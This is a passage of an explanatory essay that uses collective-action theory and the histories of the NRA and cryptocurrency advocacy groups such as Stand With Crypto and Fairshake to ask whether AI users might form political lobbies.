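# How users of a technology became political lobbies, and what that predicts for AI users

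## What a user lobby is and how a base rate is made

Hundreds of millions of people use microwave ovens, e-mail and web search, but hardly any of them belong to an organization that lobbies legislators on behalf of those users. A few groups of technology users have built such organizations, including gun owners in the United States and, later, holders of cryptocurrency (digital money that runs without a central bank), people who want to repair their own devices, and video game players. Understanding why these groups organized and most others did not could help predict whether AI users will organize in response to lawmakers, who have begun to regulate AI systems.

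A user lobby is a standing organization that speaks for the users of a technology and tries to change or block laws. This excludes crowds that gather and disperse. The textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the example of the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011. Some protesters drafted demands, while others rejected the idea of having demands or leaders, and according to the chapter, the movement had no effect on public policy. It fell short of the chapter's definition of an organized group, which knows its interests, turns them into a political program, acts on the program together, and can reward or punish politicians. The part of an organization that lobbies, rates candidates or spends on elections is its political arm, and a club of users can exist for decades without one.

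An industry lobby represents suppliers, the firms that make or run the technology users depend on. Suppliers and users often want the same law, so who funds a lobby and who decides its positions are better evidence of whose lobby it is than the positions themselves. In a consumer boycott, consumers refuse to buy from a company to make it change its behavior, which requires neither a law nor a lasting organization. Company-led mobilization is political action by users that a supplier starts, pays for or directs, as when a company uses its app to ask customers to write to their city council. Political scientists call the influence a firm gets from such customers platform power. These categories overlap in practice, since some organizations have real members and also take a supplier's money.

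Few lobbies of any kind represent ordinary people. The same chapter counts 13,776 organized interests in a 2006 directory of Washington representatives. Corporations made up 36 percent of them, trade and other business associations 11 percent, and public interest groups 4 percent.

### Why large groups rarely organize

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people in large groups mostly would not act on a common interest, even if every member wanted the same thing and knew it. Social scientists had long assumed that they would. A favorable law is a public good for the group because nobody can keep its benefits from the members who did nothing to pass it, so each member does best if the others do the work.

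The argument comes down to an inequality. A self-interested member acts only if

benefit to the member × difference the member makes > cost to the member.

In an invented case, ten million people own a device, and a proposed law would cost each of them $50, so stopping it is worth $500 million to them together. A $5 million campaign would raise the chance of stopping the law by 50 percentage points, an expected gain of $250 million for the group. But an owner who gives $20 pays for one 250,000th of the campaign and, if every dollar helps equally, raises the chance of success by two in a million. With $50 at stake, that owner's expected gain is a hundredth of a cent.

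A person would need to have $10 million at stake before paying the $20 made sense. No owner has that much riding on the law, but the firm that makes the device might, and with more than $10 million at stake the firm would come out ahead by funding the entire campaign alone. Olson's algebra gives the same threshold in another form. A member will pay for everything if that member's share of the group's gain exceeds the cost divided by the gain, which here is $5 million over $250 million, or 2 percent. Each owner's share is one ten-millionth. Olson called large groups like this one "latent".

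Large groups have a second disadvantage. Before the campaign wins anything, someone has to find the members, get them to agree and pay a staff, which takes more work and money as the group grows. Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, gave consumers as the clearest example, because there is no major country where most of them belong to an organization that works mainly in their interest.

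Olson argued that sensible people would hold back even if they saw that everyone loses when everyone does, because one missing payer does not noticeably raise the burden on any other, so nobody else changes course. He also observed that no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism.

Olson's argument is weaker when taking part requires almost no time, effort or money. He conceded in a footnote that many people vote or sign petitions without considering what it requires of them, and he cited Samuel Johnson's remark that the English would gladly have voted to restore the exiled Stuart kings but would not have given twenty shillings to do it. A million signatures on a petition is therefore poor evidence that users would pay dues.

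Some large groups do organize, of course. Olson explained them by what he called selective incentives, rewards that go only to members or punishments that fall only on non-members. A labor union can make membership a condition of the job. A group of technology users has no such hold over anyone, so it needs selective benefits, meaning goods only members get, such as insurance, training or discounts. These add a term to the left side of the inequality:

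(benefit × difference) + selective benefit > cost.

Since the first product is nearly zero, whether someone joins depends on the selective benefit. Suppose a club charges $40 a year and spends $30 of it on an insurance policy for the member and $10 on lobbying. Someone who values the policy at $45 will join even if they don't care about the lobbying. Olson concluded that the big economic lobbies are by-products of organizations that people join for other reasons. He also noticed that the club needs some advantage its rivals lack, because in a fully competitive market another insurer would sell the same policy for $30. Membership figures are a weak measure of conviction, because people may stay for the insurance while disliking the politics.

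The American Association of Retired Persons fits this account well. Together, it and its sister organization, the National Retired Teachers Association, grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, attributed the growth to medical insurance, tours and discounts for older people.

Walker's wider evidence is less favorable to Olson's theory. His survey of American interest groups in 1980 and 1981 drew 564 usable responses. About a fifth came from citizen groups, which were open to anyone regardless of occupation and would include most user lobbies. Only about 15 percent of the citizen groups offered insurance, and insurance commissions and direct services brought in roughly 1 percent of their revenue. They relied heavily on patrons. About 89 percent had received outside money to get started, compared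 with 34 percent of the groups from profit-making occupations. In 1980, gifts and grants from non-members still supplied 43 percent of the citizen groups' income, more than dues did, and most of that money came from wealthy individuals and foundations. Technology users have another potential patron in the supplier, whose stake may well exceed the $10 million threshold in the example.

### Threats, organizers and concentrated costs

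Olson was attacking the view of the political scientist David Truman, who held in 1951 that groups form when some change disturbs people's lives. In Truman's account, those affected discover a common interest and organize, which disturbs others, who then organize too. Walker found some support for this in the business groups that organized to defend themselves against the new pollution, safety and consumer rules of the 1960s and 1970s. But he also found that more than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in his survey formed after 1965, the year Medicare became law, so in that field many of the groups followed a new benefit.

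In the arithmetic above, a threat raises the benefit but doesn't change the difference a contribution makes. If the law would cost each owner $5,000 instead of $50, the expected return on the $20 rises to one cent. Truman's side also argued that politicians foresee the anger of groups that have not yet organized and treat them with care. Olson answered that this is very hard to test, because whenever a group stays quiet, a defender can say the threat was not serious. He was right, and the remedy is to judge how serious a threat was before looking at how anyone responded.

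According to Wikisum's *Hansen*, a set of graduate students' notes on a 1985 article written in reply, people do join groups mainly for political goals. If the notes are accurate, people join most readily when they stand to lose something they already have.

Robert Salisbury turned from the members to the organizers in a 1969 article that Heinz (2010), in *Robert H. Salisbury*, described as still influential four decades later. Salisbury treated the founder of a group as an entrepreneur who puts up time and money, offers members a package of benefits, and receives dues and often a salaried job in return. The group lasts as long as both sides find the trade worthwhile. The benefits may include good company or the satisfaction of voicing a conviction. Olson was wary of counting a warm feeling as a benefit, because every donation would then be rational by definition and no fact could refute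 the theory. Salisbury's account also makes the founding of a lobby harder to forecast, because it depends partly on when a capable organizer turns up. He later stressed that corporations and public bodies lobby without having to recruit members.

James Q. Wilson asked who benefits from a change in policy and who bears the costs. A law that costs ten firms $50 million each and a law that costs ten million people $50 each both cost $500 million in total, but the ten firms will fight and the ten million people probably won't. Wilson called the first kind of cost concentrated and the second diffuse. When benefits are concentrated and costs are diffuse, he called the result client politics, and the page *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives river and harbor works as an example. When costs are concentrated and benefits are diffuse, as in closing a tax loophole, he called it entrepreneurial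 politics, because somebody has to take up the cause of people who barely notice their gains. In interest group politics, both costs and benefits are concentrated, so two concentrated sides oppose each other, and in majoritarian politics both are diffuse.

Policy effects are usually diffuse among users, but not always. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains that Wilson classified changes in policy, so the same technology can produce a diffuse dispute one year and a concentrated one the next. Owners barely notice a small tax on every device, but a ban on one use heavily affects the minority whose work or main pastime depends on it.

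*Assessing the Lay of the Land* replaces Wilson's test with the simpler question of whether each side has organized, on the ground that politics itself shapes who bears the costs. That may well be better for predicting a vote in Congress, but it can't help predict whether users will organize, because it requires knowing whether they have.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an event happened. The reference class is the set of past cases that someone judges comparable.

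Suppose a commuter wonders whether tomorrow's train will be late. It ran late on 30 of the last 200 working days, which gives a base rate of 15 percent. But snow is forecast, and the train ran late on six of the eight snowy days in that period, or 75 percent. The snowy days are more like tomorrow, but with only eight of them, one late train more or less would change the rate by about 12 points. Neither set of days is the correct one to use, and a sensible commuter would choose a figure between the two rates, probably nearer the higher. It would be a serious mistake to count only the days the commuter remembers because the train was late, which researchers call selection on the outcome.

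Gun owners and cryptocurrency holders come to mind as user lobbies because they organized, so the reference class has to include all technologies in mass use, whether or not their users organized. Groups that failed are easily missed. Walker's survey covered only groups that still existed in 1980, and he warned that citizen groups probably don't last as long as occupational ones, which would make citizen groups seem a more recent development than they were.

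Two further choices, what counts as one group and what time limit to set, can change the rate a good deal. If owners of tractors, phones and wheelchairs count as three groups, a single repair campaign becomes three successes. A forecaster can apply the rate to a new technology only if it includes a time limit, for example that 10 percent of user groups form a lobby within twenty years of mass use.

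### The five dates

Five dates make the cases comparable. A threat here means a proposed or actual law, ban or withdrawal of service that would take something from the users.

| Date | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Mass use | The year when about one adult in ten in the country uses the technology, or the decade when use became ordinary if no count survives | The invention or first sale |
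| First user organization | The founding of a lasting body of users, political or not | A trade association, or a single petition |
| First serious threat | A formal step, such as a bill, a proposed rule or a supplier's announcement, toward taking away something users already have | Hostile press coverage or a politician's remark |
| First political arm | The first year in which a user organization lobbies, rates candidates or spends on elections | Advice to members about existing law |
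| First policy win | A law or official rule that passes, changes or fails as the organization wanted, after it campaigned | A result that came before the campaign, or one that rests only on the organization's own claim of credit |

The last date is the hardest to judge. When a supplier lobbied for the same result, it may be impossible to separate the users' contribution from the supplier's, and the win is best recorded as joint.

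The order of events can also help test the theories. If Truman was right, a serious threat should come shortly before the first organization forms. Olson's by-product theory implies that the organization forms first, for sport, insurance or company, and starts lobbying later. If Walker was right about patrons, a patron should have given money around the time of the founding.

Some cases will lack one or more of the dates because the event has not happened. The longer a technology has been in mass use, the more a missing date suggests that the event never will. The absence of a user lobby after fifty years is fair evidence that none is coming, but after three years it is hardly evidence.

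## Gun owners in the United States

The National Rifle Association (NRA), which most Americans know as the gun lobby, began in 1871 as a marksmanship club with no interest in changing laws. Two Civil War veterans founded it after seeing how little the typical recruit knew about firearms, according to a podcast from The Trace, a newsroom that covers guns. In the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, 40 to 60 percent of Americans who held property already owned a working gun, so gun owners had gone well over a century without a national organization.

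### What members got for joining

The NRA grew slowly until the federal government began supporting it. In 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt signed a law that let it buy surplus military rifles at cost and resell them to civilians, and he and later presidents gave it money for national shooting matches. For decades civilians had to join the NRA to get a surplus army rifle, until a federal court struck down the rule in 1979. Access to these rifles was the kind of selective benefit Olson described, because no rival club could offer it.

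Members also got a monthly magazine, *American Rifleman*, along with instruction, competitions and companionship at a local rifle club. After the Second World War, the NRA set up a firearms safety program and recruited hunters. Membership grew from 84,000 in 1945 to 155,000 in 1946 and 300,000 in 1956.

The NRA could lobby with little extra effort because it had already recruited its members through target shooting. It could warn them about a bill in a magazine they already received. The clubs also gave it a presence in local politics, though its leaders were careful not to let politics divide them. Literary Hub's *Once Upon a Time, the NRA Stood Up to the Gun Industry* reprints advice from the 1930s that clubs could have great influence in local elections but should never split over a political argument.

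By 2017 the NRA's firearms training programs drew more than a million participants a year. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe wrote in Good Authority's *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (2017) that the NRA had for decades used these programs both to teach people to shoot and to spread a political idea of what a gun owner is.

### From the Sullivan Law to 1986

New York's Sullivan Law of 1911, which passed the state assembly with 148 of 150 votes, required a permit to buy a handgun. According to the historian Patrick J. Charles, in *How Long Has the NRA Been Fighting Gun Control?*, the editors of shooting magazines and a little-known club, the United States Revolver Association, feared that other states would copy it. They attacked the law in print, and the association promoted its own state gun bills, which even supporters of gun control praised. The NRA worked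 alongside the association at first. In 1932 Governor Franklin Roosevelt vetoed the two groups' bill to repeal and replace the Sullivan Law, and the NRA then took over the cause.

After gangsters took up the Thompson submachine gun, Franklin Roosevelt's administration wanted a federal law to register certain weapons and tax their transfer at $200, about $4,600 in current dollars according to Reason's *The 'No Compromise' NRA Is Neither New nor Uncompromising*. The first draft covered handguns as well as machine guns. In 1934 the NRA set up a Legislative Division and began mailing alerts to its members, who flooded Congress with letters and telegrams. Congress removed handguns from the bill, which became the National Firearms Act.

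The NRA's president at the time, Karl Frederick, sounded more open to gun restrictions than a modern gun lobbyist. He told a House committee that he did not believe in the "general promiscuous toting of guns" and that the law should sharply restrict carrying them in public. Asked whether the bill violated the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, he replied that he had not studied it from that angle. The NRA also supported the Federal Firearms Act of 1938, which licensed gun dealers and barred felons from buying guns.

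Congress passed few gun laws before the 1960s. In 1963, Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy with a rifle he had bought by mail through an advertisement in *American Rifleman*, and the NRA's top executive, Franklin Orth, said publicly that some new control was reasonable. After the murders of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert Kennedy, Congress passed the Gun Control Act of 1968. It restricted mail-order sales, set a minimum age for buyers, required serial numbers on guns and barred sales to people with a history of drug use or involuntary psychiatric commitment. President Johnson had wanted it to go further.

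In 1969 a majority of a presidential commission recommended taking handguns from anyone who could not show a special need for one. Members of Congress introduced 150 gun control bills in 1975 alone. That year the NRA created its lobbying arm, the Institute for Legislative Action, under Harlon Carter, who opposed all gun control.

Carter's superiors were less interested in politics. They had bought land in New Mexico for an outdoor center that would teach camping and conservation as well as shooting, and they considered moving the headquarters from Washington to Colorado. In 1976 they fired several dozen employees who sided with the hard-liners. Carter's allies brought walkie-talkies to the annual meeting in Cincinnati in May 1977, and they knew parliamentary procedure well. The members voted out all but one of the top officers, put Carter in charge and gave themselves more power over the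 organization.

NRA membership tripled between 1977 and 1984. In 1980 the NRA endorsed Ronald Reagan for president. Lacombe (2021), in *A Culmination and a Crossroads*, treats this endorsement as the real start of the group's alliance with the Republican Party. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 loosened parts of the 1968 law and prohibited a federal registry of guns, although it banned civilians from buying newly made machine guns.

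### The dispute over 1977

In the familiar account, hard-liners turned the National Rifle Association (NRA) from a sporting club into a lobby at its 1977 meeting in Cincinnati. The law professor Adam Winkler supported this account by claiming that a reader could go through issue after issue of the NRA's magazine, *American Rifleman*, from the 1940s and 1950s without finding a mention of the Second Amendment.

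Sociologist David Yamane's *How A-Political Was the National Rifle Association Before the Cincinnati Revolt* (Gun Culture 2.0, 2017) examines one issue of the NRA's magazine from each of 1949, 1951 and 1953. All three had a bulletin on pending gun laws. The 1949 bulletin thanked members for acting promptly against bills it considered unwise, and the 1953 one told them to contact their state legislators if they wanted to keep "their right to keep and bear arms". Three issues are a tiny sample, but they are enough to show that the NRA was not completely apolitical before the revolt.

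Charles dates the NRA's own lobbying further back, to the mid-to-late 1920s, in Columbia University Press' *Q&A* about his book *Vote Gun*. McKevitt (2024), in *Patrick J. Charles. Vote Gun*, a review in a leading history journal, found the case convincing and called the usual story "near-mythical". The NRA had also adopted its "no compromise" stance before Cincinnati, in 1970. Charles thinks the usual story survives mainly because the NRA worked hard to look reasonable. In 1934, for example, it told Congress that it did not oppose sensible gun control while asking its members to help defeat the bill.

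The evidence favors Charles on when the lobbying began. Before the 1970s, the NRA was already tracking bills and getting its members to write to legislators, which is lobbying. The familiar account is partly right, because the NRA had no official lobbyists in those years. The Cincinnati meeting later changed who ran the organization and how much it would concede, and the alliance with the Republicans came after that.

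If the NRA's political arm dates from the mid-1920s, it came a little over 50 years after the group's founding and about 15 years after the Sullivan Law. If it dates from the institute in 1975, those gaps are 104 and 64 years. A forecaster who believes the familiar account would conclude that a users' club can face threats for decades before a faction takes control of it. On Charles's dates, gun owners responded to a threat within a few years through the Revolver Association and within about 15 years through the NRA.

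On either account, the club existed before the threat, as Olson's by-product theory predicts. Truman's theory better explains when the club turned to politics. Yamane similarly argues in *Can We Drop the A-Political NRA Narrative Already* (Gun Culture 2.0, 2020) that the NRA has been political for as long as it has needed to be.

### Lacombe's study of gun-owner identity

By Olson's logic, an NRA member has very little reason to write to Congress. Lacombe argues that members write anyway because many of them regard owning a gun as part of who they are, and because the NRA cultivated this feeling and then appealed to it.

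He compared what the NRA told its members with what gun owners wrote in public. He digitized more than 900 issues of the NRA's *American Rifleman*, published from 1930 to 2008, according to *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners* from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. He also collected more than 3,200 letters to the editor about guns from *The New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune*, *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* and *The Arizona Republic* over the same years. He told Columbia Journalism Review (*What can we learn from decades of NRA editorials?*, 2018) that letters have an advantage over opinion polls because someone who bothers to write one evidently cares.

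The magazine ran 872 editorials in that period. Lacombe used a topic model, software that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, to pick out the 422 in which gun control made up at least two-thirds of the content. He then coded each one by hand, following rules set out in the online appendix to his book, *Coding Rules and Examples*. The main ones were these:

- **Identity language.** The editorial describes gun owners in admiring terms, or supporters of gun control in hostile ones. Insults aimed at criminals don't count.
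- **Identity framing.** The editorial presents a law as harming owners' values or way of life. An argument that the law won't reduce crime is not enough.
- **Threat.** The editorial portrays gun rights or gun owners as under threat.
- **Call to action.** The editorial asks readers to do something to protect gun rights, such as writing to a legislator.

He coded the letters for identity language and framing in the same way. A research assistant independently coded 356 documents, a random tenth of the material, and agreed with him 86 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.73.

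About 80 percent of the editorials promoted a gun-owner identity. *On “The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners” by the National Rifle Association* (Yamane, Gun Culture 2.0, 2020) lists "law abiding", "peaceable" and "patriotic" among the most frequent terms of praise. Few of the words had any necessary connection with guns, which Lacombe takes as a sign that somebody had to build the association. Nearly three-quarters of the editorials framed regulation as an attack on owners' identity, and about two-thirds portrayed owners as under threat.

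Editorials that portrayed a threat were more likely to call for action. The coefficients in Lacombe's model imply that an editorial discussing policy and using identity language had about a 51 percent chance of calling for action if it portrayed a threat, and about a 13 percent chance if it didn't. Identity language made no clear difference once he accounted for threat.

Nearly two-thirds of the letters to newspapers against gun control used identity language. Far fewer than half of the letters in favor did, usually to cast the NRA as a villain. The letters against gun control also changed as the magazine's editorials changed, and words of praise for gun owners appeared in the magazine before they appeared in the newspapers.

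Lacombe concluded that the NRA "does seem to be the driver of this identity". The order of events is consistent with that, and is better evidence than a resemblance between editorials and letters alone. It isn't conclusive, because a new bill or a notorious shooting could have prompted the same thoughts in the NRA's writers and ordinary owners, with the NRA's writers publishing theirs first. The letters don't show whether the people who wrote them read the magazine. Those people were also unusually engaged, and an editor chose which letters to print, so the letters can't show how most owners felt.

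The comparison with supporters of gun control has a different weakness. Their letters might have been less personal than gun owners' letters even if the NRA had never existed, because a gun owner stands to lose a possession and a pastime, and most people who want stricter laws have no similar loss to describe.

People who already have a strong gun-owner identity may also be more likely to join the NRA. Surveys find that gun owners who have contact with the NRA tend to have a stronger identity, but so do those who take part in social activities around guns. Other scholars think the identity has deeper roots. *From American Riflemen to American Rifleman* (Babitzke 2020) traces it to personal and social commitments to a mythologized national past, and *Race, Rights, and Rifles* (Filindra 2023) traces it to ideas of armed civic duty and white male supremacy that date from the American Revolution.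 Lacombe accepts that the NRA borrowed existing themes from rural life and military service. To separate the NRA's effect from these other influences, a study would need to compare owners whom the NRA's magazine or courses reached at different times for reasons unrelated to politics.

The study is good evidence that an organization can spread a political identity and sustain it for decades, but much weaker evidence that an organization could create one among users who start with little in common.

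### Whether gun owners act and vote on the issue

Gun owners are unusually active in politics. Lacombe cites surveys in which they are much more likely than supporters of gun control to contact public officials and to vote on this issue alone, and NRA members are more likely to contact officials than other owners are. Gun owners' letters and calls to Congress far outnumbered those from gun control supporters in the 1930s, the 1960s and 2013.

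Money seems to have mattered less. The NRA's lobbying budget was around $3 million in 2015, about a fifteenth of what the National Association of Realtors spent, according to a *New Yorker* article that Yamane quotes.

Charles doubts that the NRA and its allies swung the races they took credit for from 1968 on, and argues that large volumes of mail mislead politicians about how many votes they would lose by supporting gun control. But politicians believed the lobby could defeat them. Hugh Scott, a senior Republican senator, withdrew his support for gun registration in 1970 because he worried that he could lose reelection over it. Even an exaggerated reputation for punishing opponents can change votes in Congress.

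Gun ownership has since become partisan. In Lacombe's analysis of a 2017 survey of 3,663 adults, owners leaned more Republican than non-owners of the same race, sex, education, region and ideology. Among owners, NRA members approved more strongly of President Trump than non-members with the same party and ideology did. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the NRA moved its members toward the Republican Party or attracted people who already leaned Republican.

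### The NRA's decline

The NRA used to claim 5 million members, or about one in 17 of the roughly 86 million American adults who own guns. It has lost many of them, and its revenue from dues is a better guide than its membership claims. *How the NRA Spends Revenue 2024* (Paddock Post, 2026) reports that this revenue fell from $170 million in 2018 to $98 million in 2021. By 2024 it was $51.7 million, according to The Washington Times (2026), about 70 percent less than in 2018.

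Much of the NRA's trouble came from its leaders. New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the organization in 2020, accusing them of misusing its money. The NRA filed for bankruptcy in January 2021, but a judge dismissed the case. Wayne LaPierre, who had run the organization since 1991, resigned in January 2024, and a jury found the next month that he had misspent its funds. NOTUS's *The NRA Is Selling Off Its Investments to Make Ends Meet* reported that the NRA sold nearly $40 million of its investments that year, which left it with less than $33 million. It also cut spending on the publications and legislative programs that had made it effective.

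In January 2026 the NRA (2026) announced a lawsuit against its charity, the NRA Foundation, accusing it of withholding money from NRA programs. The NRA's president put the cut at about 40 percent in American Rifleman's *Getting You Up to Speed*. The NRA's finances had shown some signs of recovery by then. The Reload (2026) found that the combined net assets of the NRA and its affiliates grew 13.7 percent in 2025 as legal costs fell, but income from dues dropped another 7.2 percent.

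The NRA's election spending fell from a record $55 million in 2016 to $11 million in 2024, and it furloughed dozens of employees before the 2026 midterms, according to Scripps News' *NRA cuts spending, staff as it prepares for midterms*. Owners who consider the NRA too willing to compromise can turn to Gun Owners of America or the Second Amendment Foundation.

Gun owners' political influence has held up much better than the NRA has. By 2022, 25 states had dropped the permit requirement for carrying a concealed gun, mostly since 2010, and four more did so in 2023 and 2024, when the NRA was at its weakest in decades. In July 2025 Congress cut the 1934 act's $200 tax on silencers and short-barreled rifles and shotguns to zero. But Congress also passed a modest gun control law in June 2022 over the NRA's objections.

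The most likely reason is the NRA's alliance with the Republican Party. Lacombe argued in 2021 that the party's support had often kept gun control off the agenda, so the NRA no longer had to rely on mass letter-writing. He also warned that the NRA could end up isolated if the party abandoned Trump, but the party did not do so. Gun owners may therefore still be benefiting from political influence that the NRA built up over decades, and a few years is too short to tell whether that influence will last without a strong organization to renew it.

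### The five dates for gun owners

| Event | Date | Basis and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Mass use | Eighteenth century | Estimates of ownership among property holders; no national count survives |
| First user organization | 1871 | Founding of the NRA as a marksmanship club |
| First serious threat | 1911 | New York's Sullivan Law; many frontier towns had earlier banned carrying guns in public, but not owning them |
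| First political arm | By the mid-1920s | Charles's dating of NRA lobbying; the Revolver Association was campaigning earlier, and the familiar account would give 1975 or 1977 |
| First policy win | 1934 | Congress removed handguns from the National Firearms Act after the NRA's letter campaign; Charles also credits the Revolver Association with earlier successes in the states |

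## Cryptocurrency holders

A company founded the largest organization of cryptocurrency holders more than fourteen years after the technology appeared, and the organization was political from the start. Gun owners, by contrast, had a national club for about half a century before it took up lobbying.

### From Bitcoin to the tax fight of 2021

Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency to catch on, launched in January 2009. In 2012 some of its early developers and businesspeople set up the Bitcoin Foundation, which sold memberships to individuals and companies. The foundation's lawyer testified before a Senate committee in 2013, and it hired Washington lobbyists in 2014, so holders briefly had something close to a user lobby. But Mt. Gox, an exchange run by one of the foundation's founding directors, collapsed in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoins, most of them its customers'. In 2015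 another director announced that the foundation was effectively bankrupt. A sample of only today's crypto groups would leave out the foundation.

Its successors depended less on individual holders. Coin Center, a research and advocacy group founded in 2014, runs on donations. The Chamber of Digital Commerce, founded the same year, and the Blockchain Association, founded in 2018, are trade associations. The industry faced new state regulation and had little standing in Congress. New York proposed a special license for crypto businesses in 2014, and several exchanges left the state in 2015 rather than apply, cutting off their customers there. *Crypto blitzes midterms with $176 million to support allies* (Kopecki, 2026) reports that in 2018 lawmakers could not get a room in the House or Senate office buildings for a bipartisan discussion of crypto, so they met across the street in the Library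 of Congress.

In August 2021 the Senate took up an infrastructure bill that would raise some of its money by making crypto "brokers" report their customers' trades to the tax authorities. The bill defined "broker" so loosely that it might have covered people who run the network's computers or write its software, who have no customers to report on. Trade groups, Coin Center and the digital rights group Fight for the Future urged holders to call their senators. Several senators agreed on a narrower definition, but their amendment needed unanimous consent and a single objection blocked it. President Biden signed the bill that November with the original wording.

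The bill meant a tax form for most holders, but the heavy costs would have fallen on exchanges, programmers and the people who run the network. In Wilson's terms, the costs were concentrated on suppliers. The next threat also fell mainly on suppliers, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, pursued the industry much harder after the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. The SEC eventually imposed more than $6 billion in penalties in 98 cases, according to a Georgetown University study that Kopecki cites. In some of those cases it accused firms of cheating their customers, so holders had reasons to support either side. Kristin Smith, who helped establish the Blockchain Association, told Kopecki that for the industry "the only way out was to show political force".

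### How Stand With Crypto works

Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, launched Stand With Crypto in August 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Kopecki identifies Coinbase's chief policy officer, Faryar Shirzad, as the architect of both this group and Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC. Stand With Crypto is a nonprofit and does not have to disclose its donors.

Visitors to Stand With Crypto's website can sign up for free as "advocates", and Coinbase has promoted the group inside its trading app. By March 2026, the group counted more than 2.7 million advocates, 675,000 of whom had joined in 2025 (Stand With Crypto, 2026). It had chapters in all 50 states and a program for 37 college campuses.

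Much of the group's influence comes from grading every candidate for Congress on crypto friendliness, based on public statements, votes and answers to its questionnaire. The number of members of Congress with an A rose from 96 when the group launched to 332 by October 2026. Some of that rise reflects real support, since Congress passed a crypto law in between, but candidates can also improve their grades by changing what they say. Mike Rogers, a Republican who ran for the Senate in Michigan, said in 2017 that he was no fan of Bitcoin and that nearly all of its use was illicit. He had changed his position by 2024, but Fairshake spent more than $10 million supporting his opponent. He complained that "the price to go from an 'F' to an 'A' is $3 million", according to White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*. White tracks the crypto industry's political money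 and is one of the industry's sharpest critics.

The group also counts its advocates by district. For 2026 it chose eight House districts with many advocates and narrow past margins. It endorsed incumbents of both parties in six of them and opposed the incumbents in the other two. It then planned to reach advocates with text messages, mail, online advertising and local events. A representative who won by 3,000 votes and hears that 6,000 advocates live in the district may well decide not to fight over crypto. But most of those advocates will vote for their usual party, so the count overstates how many votes the issue could change.

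Endorsements are a poor test of the group's power because it tends to endorse likely winners. In 2024 it endorsed 39 candidates, 32 of them incumbents. White (2026) points out in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that forecasters gave 27 of the 39 at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

A sign-up shows much less commitment than a paid membership. It takes a minute and happens once, so an advocate who sold every coin in 2024 could still be on the list in 2026, while members of the National Rifle Association have to keep paying dues to stay. Olson's warning about petitions also applies here. In early 2026 Stand With Crypto released a free digital collectible in honor of friendly members of Congress, and people claimed it more than 3 million times on the first day. Those claims outnumbered the advocates on the group's list, which suggests how little effort a click takes.

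Voting takes more effort than clicking, but a voter has to choose one candidate on all issues at once, so someone can sincerely sign up to support crypto and then vote based on grocery prices. Canvassing is better evidence of commitment. EconoTimes' *Stand With Crypto Mobilizes Advocates Across 21 U.S. Midterm Races* (2026) reports that advocates from 24 state chapters knocked on doors and made phone calls before the November election, though a few dozen volunteers in each state could have done this.

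Stand With Crypto began as a company-led campaign and has since acquired some features of a user lobby. It is less clear whether it could take a position that Coinbase opposed. Its chapter presidents wrote to the Senate in defense of stablecoin rewards, which are payments to customers who keep dollar-backed tokens with an exchange. Holders like the payments and exchanges use them to attract customers, so the chapter presidents could have been acting for either group.

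### Fairshake, the 2024 elections and the stablecoin law

Fairshake, which does not claim to have members, raises money from companies and spends it on elections, mostly through two affiliates: Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. By early 2026 it had raised $129 million in new money for the midterms. By White's count, $56 million of that came from Coinbase, $48 million from the payments company Ripple and $24 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, leaving about $1 million from everyone else.

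Fairshake's first well-known target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman from California who ran for the Senate in 2024. It spent about $10 million against her, and she lost in the March primary. According to Duhigg (2024), in *Silicon Valley's Influence Game*, the message to other politicians was that crypto's friends would get help and its opponents would be attacked. A former Coinbase employee told Duhigg that the aim was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive", meaning their reelection, and never to explain crypto (Axios, *Silicon Valley's political muscles*, 2024).

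White puts crypto spending on the 2024 elections at $130 million, and The Nation (2026) describes Fairshake's share as a record for an industry-funded group. Kopecki gives $196 million for Fairshake alone, probably because that figure includes payments other than direct spending on races. Crypto super PACs supported 58 candidates, of whom 53 won, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The industry's most valuable victory was the defeat of Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Fairshake took credit for it, but Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that day, and Brown might well have lost anyway.

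In April 2025 Congress repealed part of the broker rule that had grown out of the infrastructure law. President Trump signed the Genius Act on July 18, 2025, after it passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122. It created the first federal rules for stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for a dollar. Both margins were much larger than the number of seats Fairshake could plausibly have changed. If its money helped pass the bill, it probably did so by making sitting members hope for its support or fear its opposition. The bill also had the support of Trump, whose family earned about $2.3 billion from crypto between mid-2024 and April 2026, according to a Reuters estimate.

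Holders gained some protection from the Genius Act, which requires issuers to keep a dollar in safe assets for every dollar of tokens. But the law also bars issuers from paying interest to holders, a ban the banks wanted. Firms got a legal way to do business, which was their main request.

### Whether holders vote on crypto

Politicians have reason to fear crypto holders as a bloc only if a candidate's position on crypto would change how they vote. The industry has commissioned several polls to show that it would. In Stand With Crypto's survey of 1,000 owners and advocates in battleground states, 64 percent of owners were enthusiastic about voting for candidates who support the industry, and 47 percent said they could support a candidate who agreed with them on crypto even if they disagreed on other things. The Digital Chamber, formerly the Chamber of Digital Commerce, drew a similar conclusion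 from a 2025 poll of 800 crypto investors, whom it presented as swing voters. In a Coinbase-funded poll of the general public, 36 percent said they would be more likely to back a supporter of the industry's main bill (Mueller, 2026, *Crypto industry poll touts benefits of its top Hill priority*).

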